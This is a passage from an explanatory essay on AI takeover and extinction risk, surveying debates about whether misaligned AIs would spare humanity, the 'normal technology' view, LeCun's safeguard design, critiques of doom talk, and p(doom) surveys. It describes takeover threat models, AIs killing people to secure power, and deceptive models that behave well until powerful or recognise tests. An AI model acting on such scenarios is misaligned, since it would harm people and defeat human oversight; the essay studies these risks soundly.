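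A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised another difficulty with relying on an AI's slight concern for humans. Suppose that sparing the Earth delays the AI's expansion enough that it loses one in every billion galaxies it could have reached. That is a negligible share of the total, but the AI might not think in shares. It might compare the Earth with a galaxy of a hundred billion stars and prefer the galaxy. Similarly, someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

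Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, where an agent will give up a small share of what it has, however much it gains. People often care in this way. Even someone devoted to doing as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He thinks AI could easily care in this way too, while his critics think this is a human quirk that a more consistent mind would lack.

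If slight concern is to save us, as Christiano thinks it would, it has to be more specific than "a tiny bit of kindness" suggests. The AI would have to care about the people who actually exist, treat them roughly as they wish, and set something aside for them even when it could get more of what it wanted by not doing so. Soares and Yudkowsky have to assume that training would leave no such concern, and that no bargain would make up for its absence. But an AI that learned from human writing might well pick up this concern, and it's hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that it wouldn't.

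### Killing people in order to win

An AI that was willing to spare people could still kill them if it was in a hurry or in danger. Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals. But in a war it could mean losing everything, so neither side could risk the delay of protecting the Earth's climate or leaving its resources alone.

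A weaker AI might also be more dangerous to people than a stronger one. Carl Shulman, another researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, points out that a mature AI civilization could easily assign several superintelligent police to every human, so it wouldn't need to kill anyone to be safe. An AI only slightly more capable than all of humanity would have to guard against sabotage, missiles and rival AIs, and might see mass killing as the safest way to win.

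Greenblatt doubts that killing people would always help an AI take control. Human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and an AI might gain power gradually without provoking a desperate response. Some of his readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. He replied that governments living on mineral wealth also need few of their citizens.

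Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, he also gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction, about 5% that killing during the takeover or to keep power would, and 4% that the AIs would actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. Together these come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average he expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity. His definition of death includes rewiring people against their will until they are effectively someone else.

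These figures are guesses from what Greenblatt calls low-effort notes. He later put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at 35%, up from about 25%. The figures still show how far apart the two sides are. Greenblatt and Christiano expect a catastrophe that may well kill billions, but they think human survival after a takeover is a serious possibility, whereas Yudkowsky gives it little credence.

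### Whether survival would be much better

Many people who work on AI risk say this dispute matters less than it seems. Carlsmith treats permanent disempowerment as almost certainly an existential catastrophe, whether or not the AI systems kill anyone. Greenblatt says people should probably do the same things about AI whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%.

Their reasoning depends on how much they think humanity could achieve. Suppose people could eventually settle a million star systems, each as good as ours. If an AI took over and left them only the solar system, they would lose 999,999 of those systems, and if it killed them they would lose one more. Someone who values the future by adding up what is in it would therefore see extinction as only slightly worse than losing control and surviving. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether people would survive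 in some corner of the universe, because he mainly cares about making the whole of it wonderful.

This reasoning leaves out what most people care about. Shulman told Soares that people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling them they will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, would frighten them into supporting a cause they might not share. He compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he does expect people to die. He also suspects that people who say they care mainly about their own families would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

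Shulman seems right about honesty, and his point about values is also hard to dismiss. Almost no one who has ever lived had any influence over humanity's long-term future. A medieval peasant couldn't even choose her rulers, but her life could still be full of things worth having. If an AI let people live in peace with their families for thousands of years, it would be odd to call that nearly as bad as killing them all.

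But the peasant was ruled by other people, and her descendants could overthrow them. If humanity were permanently disempowered, no later generation could overthrow the AI. People would get only what the AI chose to give them, with no recourse if it stopped.

Survival might also be much worse than a quiet life in one solar system. An AI that learned a little kindness from human writing might also have learned a little cruelty or love of power. Greenblatt notes that some outcomes for people now alive could be as bad as death or worse, including cases where someone uses them to make a threat. He considers active hostility unlikely. Even so, the chance that people would be glad to have survived a takeover could be lower than the chance that they would survive it.

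Unlike disempowerment, extinction can't turn out to be temporary. Even if disempowerment were permanent, the people living through it couldn't be certain of that. The AIs might turn against one another, come to see people differently, or make a mistake. As long as some people were alive, they could hope to regain control of their future, though they would have very little power to bring that about.

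## Reasons to think AI will stay under human direction

Many people who expect AI to transform the world also expect it to stay under human control. They think people will go on owning, regulating and arguing about it, as they do with electricity. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find a wide range of opinion within this camp. Some think machines will do nearly all paid work, but even they expect people to remain owners and consumers in a recognisable economy.

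### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most influential version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but doubt that greater capability turns quickly into economic change or into power over people.

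They separate three stages that news about AI tends to conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of the products through society, which can require new habits, new laws and differently organised firms. Diffusion can take decades, even for something a laboratory invented in a year.

When electricity reached factories, owners at first swapped their central steam engines for electric generators and saved little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to realise that electric power could go anywhere on the factory floor, then rebuild their factories around the production line and change how they trained and hired workers.

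AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car that learns by trial and error can kill someone.

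AI can also have many users who each use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, though hours of use are still a better measure of adoption than the number of users.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they argue that people owe theirs mostly to knowledge and tools. Modern humans hardly differ biologically from their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI. They expect people with AI to keep up with AI alone at most tasks, except those that reward speed, such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than let the program choose the moves.

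On this view, people lose control only if capable AI systems first gain a great deal of power and then use it against human interests. Most people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep it from gaining power, so they work on alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power AI systems have. A company can give an AI access only to the files and accounts its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a market crash.

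They also expect ordinary caution to weed out dangerous systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone let it run a factory.

This would catch clumsy systems but miss one that behaved well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to detect it. They may be right, but models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes deception harder to catch.

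Narayanan and Kapoor also made two checkable predictions. They said AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can forecast, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, judges both predictions already false or soon to be. Persuasion is hard to test because participants in many experiments lose nothing by changing their minds, and changing someone's opinion is much easier than persuading them to give up their savings.

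The LessWrong reply also disputes the argument's logic. AI's effects could be gradual at first and later become unlike those of any earlier technology, so a slow start doesn't show whether they will.

### Preparing for harm instead of restricting AI

Governments could try to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and mostly oppose it. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm. Examples include strengthening computer security for hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and legally protecting whistleblowers.

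Narayanan and Kapoor argue on practical grounds against restricting powerful AI to a few companies. The techniques for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If one of those companies leaked its AI, nobody else would be ready. They also think the most likely harms come from people using AI for their own ends, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would make those harms worse.

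They admit the two policies conflict. Freely available models would help defenders and increase competition if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence much harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. However, research on AI might show that the risk is high, and by then nobody could recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded.

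The journalist Derek Thompson praised Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay in May 2026 and accepted its account of jobs, but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceding that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They still preferred resilience to restrictions, which they argued would gain little time because downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

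The concession about attackers also matters for takeover. A misaligned AI that had escaped from its developer would be in the same position as a criminal, who can break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to redesign its procedures. Slow adoption therefore limits the power people give to AI much more than the power an AI could take.

Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that the normal-technology framework holds unless something breaks the continuity with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He took the possibility of self-improvement seriously but denied that it would automatically produce superintelligence. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, so he thinks self-improvement could make systems much faster and more efficient without making them more creative. Some limits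 also lie outside the laboratory. For example, however clever a treatment's designer, its clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan's team also measured how reliable AI agents were. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of jobs, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. In the first case, a firm could hand over the jobs the agent always gets right, but in the second it would have to keep watching the agent.

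People who expect displacement can reply that AI companies face few of these barriers. Their staff can use a new model as soon as it is finished, so AI research could speed up while hospitals still run decades-old software. Narayanan's outside limits would slow a cure for cancer but would do less to slow hacking or fraud, which need no clinical trials.

Narayanan comes close to the gradual disempowerment argument when he discusses companies that AI systems own and run. He says a future with such companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and he wants politics to prevent it. In their 2025 essay, he and Kapoor put more trust in markets, noting that the self-driving company Waymo, which has a strong safety record, outlasted less careful rivals. But they admit that competition didn't make social media safe, because it is hard to trace social harms to a particular product. A slow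 loss of human influence is more like the harms of social media than like a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, although armies may face the greatest pressure to let machines decide.

### Machines without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, for whom rank brought food and mates. Orangutans are clever, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another. A machine has no such history, so making it more intelligent wouldn't make it want to dominate.

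This is a good argument against assuming that AI will behave like an ambitious human. It doesn't rebut the argument from instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power only as a means to some other goal. Russell made this point with his example of a coffee-fetching robot in a 2019 online debate with LeCun. LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

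In 2022 he published a design showing how those safeguards might work. An AI would contain a model of the world that predicts the results of possible actions. A separate part would assign each predicted result a penalty, and the AI would choose the plan with the lowest total. Engineers would fix some of the penalties permanently. For instance, a kitchen robot holding a knife would face a huge penalty for any plan it predicted would injure someone. The robot would check for this every time it acted, whereas a language model that has learned to behave well has no such built-in check.

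The safeguard depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose the robot's predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in a million as safe. A planner that considered a billion harmful plans would find about a thousand rated safe, and it would choose one of them if that plan did the job best. More capable planners search more widely, so they are more likely to find such mistakes.

Also, most companies don't use LeCun's design. He has long called language models a dead end, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would build an alternative. If he is wrong about language models, the most powerful AI could be built without the safeguards that make him confident.

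### A mathematician's objection

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) rejects one step on the way to extinction, from AI that improves parts of itself under human direction to AI that keeps improving itself, ever faster, without people. Klainerman, who studies the stability of black holes, wrote this defence of human intelligence while AI was overturning his own field. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. In early October it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, and one mathematician said the company had "annihilated" his area of research. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct.

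He points out that AlphaZero got better at chess only within a learning method that people had designed. A more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own software and can improve its ability to make later changes, but people still set its goals and tests.

Klainerman compares a self-improving AI to a living cell. Chemists have spent 70 years trying to make life from ordinary chemicals and can now produce many of the components. But reactions that work separately can spoil one another when combined, and nobody has assembled a cell that sustains itself. Klainerman expects a self-sustaining cycle of AI improvement to be harder still, because there is no natural example to copy.

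Klainerman also doubts that training can produce new ways of thinking. Developers train an AI by scoring its attempts, and he asks what score could have led anyone from Newton's physics to Einstein's. He gives another example from algebra. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by connecting the equations to the symmetries of their solutions, and his theory transformed mathematics. Klainerman thinks AI can increasingly do work like Abel's, but that work like Galois's remains human.

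Human evolution is a counterexample, because it shows that a crude score can lead to new concepts, at least given enough time. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not skill at physics, yet it produced brains that discovered relativity. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will soon surpass people at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proving theorems. Klainerman calls such confidence irresponsible.

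In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. Only weeks earlier, Klainerman had written that handing theorem-proving entirely to AI was far from reality. The proof doesn't refute him, because a human took part, but the prospect now looks much closer. Shortening a proof doesn't by itself explain why a theorem is true, though Klainerman considers shorter, more conceptual proofs a central goal of mathematics.

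Even if Klainerman is right about self-improvement, displacement remains possible. People could build superhuman AI step by step and stay involved throughout, and Carlsmith's argument for takeover doesn't require runaway self-improvement. Gradual disempowerment requires only AI that does most jobs well. Klainerman does worry about failures of control and about people using AI to concentrate power or evade responsibility. He wants companies to build powerful tools instead of machines meant to surpass people at everything. That would avoid much of the danger, but leading companies are openly trying to build the machines he warns against.

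### Predictions that failed

Sceptics have often underestimated what AI would do. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller showed that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete the sentence "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3, which was such a model, could add two-digit numbers that year. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

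LeCun also argued mathematically that language models could not produce long, correct answers. These models write one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models can now complete long programs and proofs partly because they check their work and correct mistakes.

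Narayanan and Kapoor made a milder misjudgment in 2025, when they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that coding agents had greatly reduced the work of writing and debugging code. He added that this work had been only about a third of the job, and that people still had to decide what to build and take responsibility for it.

These failures are a good reason to distrust the next claim that AI will never manage some task. They weaken arguments less when those arguments don't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers that their thesis did not rest on disappointing models. Hospitals can be slow to adopt a brilliant system, and people can refuse to give it power. LeCun's point that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate would also hold for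 a machine far cleverer than he expected. But the claim that people with AI can keep up with AI alone does depend on how capable AI is, and it gets weaker with each task where the human partner adds nothing, as in chess.

### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Some critics object less to the argument that AI could cause human extinction than to the people making it. In March 2023, Bender and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of powerful future minds distracts from harm companies are already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, adds that people who predict doom or paradise exaggerate what AI can do, which helps to sell it.

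The charge returned in September 2026, amid a wave of warnings from inside the AI companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons, while executives grow very rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed.

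AI companies have something to gain from warning that their products are dangerous. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in, and strict safety rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. But the warnings can also lead to bans and lawsuits, which is why tobacco and oil companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Butler, Turing and Good also wrote about the possibility of machines displacing humanity before any of these companies existed.

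Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt". In posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said that senior people soften their language in public and express fear in private, though outsiders can't easily verify this. Some sceptics also believe that the fear is real. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport says that talking to sources connected to the companies has increasingly convinced him that futurist ideas drive much of the companies' reckless behavior. He expects that behavior to result in cyberattacks, not extinction.

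Even proof that AI companies had bad motives for their warnings would reveal little about the danger. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. People would have to judge the claim on other grounds, such as experiments and the arguments themselves. The same applies to reassurances. LeCun worked for Meta, which had billions of dollars at stake in AI, during most of the years when he dismissed the risk, but his arguments still deserve an answer. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that executives may be acting out of self-interest and still conclude that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

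A stronger version of the criticism concerns standards of evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distinguishes real safety problems from unsubstantiated claims of extinction. According to the institute's *Press* page, she points to the rigorous methods already established in risk assessment. Engineers in that field can often test components and study past accidents. Those who expect displacement reply that no such record could exist for a superintelligence, and that waiting for one would mean waiting until an accident had happened. That reply is fair, but without such a record nobody can support a precise estimate of the risk the way an engineer could for a bridge.

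Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI, in three survey experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. People who read the existential headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

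The study is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. But an experiment with headlines can't measure what happens to newspaper space, research grants or lawmakers' time, which are limited in a way that worry is not. Bender and Gebru's complaint was partly about those.

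## How likely experts and forecasters think it is

People who work on AI often sum up their fears in one number called p(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. The term began as something of a joke. It doesn't specify which disaster, by when, or on what assumptions, so two people who both say 10% may mean different things.

A person's p(doom) can change several-fold depending on which outcomes count as doom. For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that AI takes over this century and a 25% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Their p(doom) would be 40% if permanent disempowerment counts as doom, but 10% if only extinction does.

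The time span matters just as much. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years works out to about 1.05% a year. At that rate, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54%. A 10% risk over a whole century is only about 0.1% a year. Few people expect the risk to be constant, though, and most would expect it to be highest in the years when AI first becomes capable of taking control.

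Estimates also depend on what they assume. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, and doom a 20% chance if it does, could report 20% assuming it arrives or 10% overall. Klainerman lists three researchers' figures from autumn 2026 that differ in their time frames and assumptions: over 10% within a decade, about 50% with no date, and 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

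### A typical answer of 5%

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and received 2,778 replies. They asked about extreme outcomes in four ways, and gave most questions to a random part of the sample.

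| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming machines come to beat people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

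The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. They differ because a minority gave very high numbers. Five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as in the second row. The median better shows what a typical researcher believes, but the mean may be more useful to a government that can't tell which researchers are right, because it reflects how high the highest answers are.

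The last row of the table is odd because researchers who read about loss of control gave higher answers than those who read the general question. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. No individual researcher was inconsistent, since nobody saw both questions. Psychologists have often found that an event seems more probable once someone has described how it could happen, which is a likely explanation for the higher answers.

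Forecasts of timing varied even more with the wording. Researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every *task* gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked when machines could take over every *occupation* gave 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Forecasts also depended on whether Grace's team named a probability and asked for a year, or named a year and asked for a probability. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first method produced a forecast of 17 years and the second 34 years.

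The answers still have some value, but a gap of a few percentage points between two surveys may reflect only wording. This also suggests that many researchers were forming a view as they answered. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Well over half of the researchers who answered another question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

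Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, explains that her team deliberately included severe disempowerment alongside extinction because it would effectively be the end of humanity. She concedes that this leaves it unclear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, and she suspects that the share is low. Newspapers that reported "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore misstated the result.

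Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that those results were "coming soon", but the 2023 answers still appear to be the latest the group has published.

### Three per cent with a different question

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries. The survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), was meant to let researchers raise their own concerns instead of assigning numbers to concerns chosen by others. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

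The team read the replies of all 3,718 people who answered the question in their own words and sorted them into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk accounted for 3%, or roughly 110 people.

Karanam, one of the UCL researchers, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", but her conclusion goes further than the survey does. Most homeowners pay for fire insurance, though hardly any would name fire, rather than damp or the mortgage, as their biggest worry about their house. Similarly, a researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity could easily worry more about misinformation, which she can already see.

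The categories also divide concerns about displacement. "Alignment and control", a separate heading with 4%, included people worried about letting AI make high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. "Power concentration" had another 3.9%. Someone who mainly feared that humanity would slowly lose influence might have been counted under either heading, or under jobs. The 3% therefore counts people who put existential risk first and probably misses some who put displacement first.

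The UCL survey shows that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking the way it dominates headlines. Grace's questions couldn't have revealed this, because someone asked for a probability of extinction has no way to reply that they would rather talk about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint, saying that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

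They also conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That seems only partly right, because researchers can worry about criminals using AI and still think AI will one day be far more powerful than people. The survey also took place before most of the progress that has made superintelligence harder to dismiss.

### Who replies

Most of the people invited to either survey didn't answer. About 14% finished Grace's survey, compared with about 5% for the UCL survey (5,318 of 99,516). The published response rates differ from these because they count different people. Grace's team reports 15%, which includes people who answered only some of the questions. For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started it. Grace gives 4% for the same survey, which is also correct if it counts only the 4,260 people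 the UCL team kept after leaving out, among others, those who hadn't ticked a consent box.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. One concern is that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the suspicion of bias and discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

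Grace has good answers to much of the concern that researchers alarmed by AI were more likely to respond. Her invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and she offered everyone $50, which gave the bored and the sceptical a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions stayed to the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most convincingly, the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI.

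She also found some bias in the other direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so a balanced sample might have been slightly more worried for that reason. Women also replied less often, but they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

Still, 85% of those invited did not take part. Grace's checks make a large distortion implausible, but they can only compare groups among those who did. If everyone else had put the chance at zero, the true median would be zero, though nobody thinks that is the case.

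The selection is much stronger in a poll from February 2026. Before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

People who think a danger is negligible seldom work on preventing it, so a poll of those who do will tend to produce high estimates. The organisers acknowledged this. One critic also complained that they had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, shown them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25% is best read as the opinion of one well-informed community,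 and it doesn't show whether that community is right.

Even these 59 people disagreed about what they were being asked, so some would have called a future safe that others counted as doom. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, kept shaping it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

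This is why figures of 3%, 5% and 25% can all be accurate. The 3% is the share of researchers who name existential risk as their greatest worry. The other two are probabilities, but the 5% comes from a broad group of researchers in 2023, before most of the recent progress, and the 25% comes from a few dozen people who had already chosen to work on the danger. The same researcher could consistently have estimated the probability at 5% in one survey and named fake news as their greatest worry in the other.

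### What forecasters think

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They usually know less about AI than AI researchers do, but they have practice at estimating probabilities and are less personally invested in the answer.

From June to October 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The idea was that sharing evidence would bring their forecasts closer together.

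The forecasts hardly changed. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

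Unlike the experts, the superforecasters have a track record, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections and wars. Nobody has a record of forecasting the first arrival of something, let alone human extinction, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Around four in ten of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters, so the disagreement between the two groups may partly reflect their different social circles.

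Karger's team also found that estimates of small probabilities can change greatly depending on how the question is asked. They asked ordinary college graduates how likely extinction from AI is. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

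Some people who answered "5%" in Grace's survey may have meant only "unlikely". Grace doubts it. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, and that it would be strange for 5% to mean almost nothing when 20% and 50% are meant literally. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably met other examples of rare events, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her defence is fair, but the median in her surveys was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, even though the date researchers forecast for machines that beat people at everything was 14 years earlier in the second survey. People who had connected the two questions would probably have changed both answers.

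The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and states its assumptions more explicitly than the earlier surveys did. In a "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In a "rapid" one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts then estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years.

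| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers for each scenario, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave rapid progress a 40% chance and slow progress 60%, ignoring everything in between, would get 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2% by 2100. Someone who thinks the events of 2026 have nearly ruled out the slow scenario would get a figure much closer to 10%.

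The catastrophe the panel forecast differs from displacement, and either could happen without the other. Terrorists could use AI to design a plague that kills a billion people but leaves the survivors in charge. People could also lose all influence over the next 50 years but live on comfortably, which wouldn't count as the catastrophe because nobody would have died. The panel's figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 5% or the 25%, both of which include disempowerment.

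The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause, including nuclear war and natural disease. With rapid AI progress, their estimate was 15% by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total, and the median share was about two thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Some of the forecasters thought AI would be involved in almost any future disaster, so the share attributed to it depends partly on how causes are classified.

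Superforecasters on the panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than experts did. Their median probability that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts. So the gap in the 2022 tournament probably doesn't come from general optimism about AI. It is easier to explain if superforecasters, like Carlsmith, expect accidents but also expect people to react to them. Some of the panel did predict that early disasters would lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

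### Whether knowing about AI helps

AI researchers know how the technology works and which problems have proved hard for it. That should help them predict what AI will be able to do, but it is little help in predicting how armies, voters or courts would respond, and a p(doom) depends on both.

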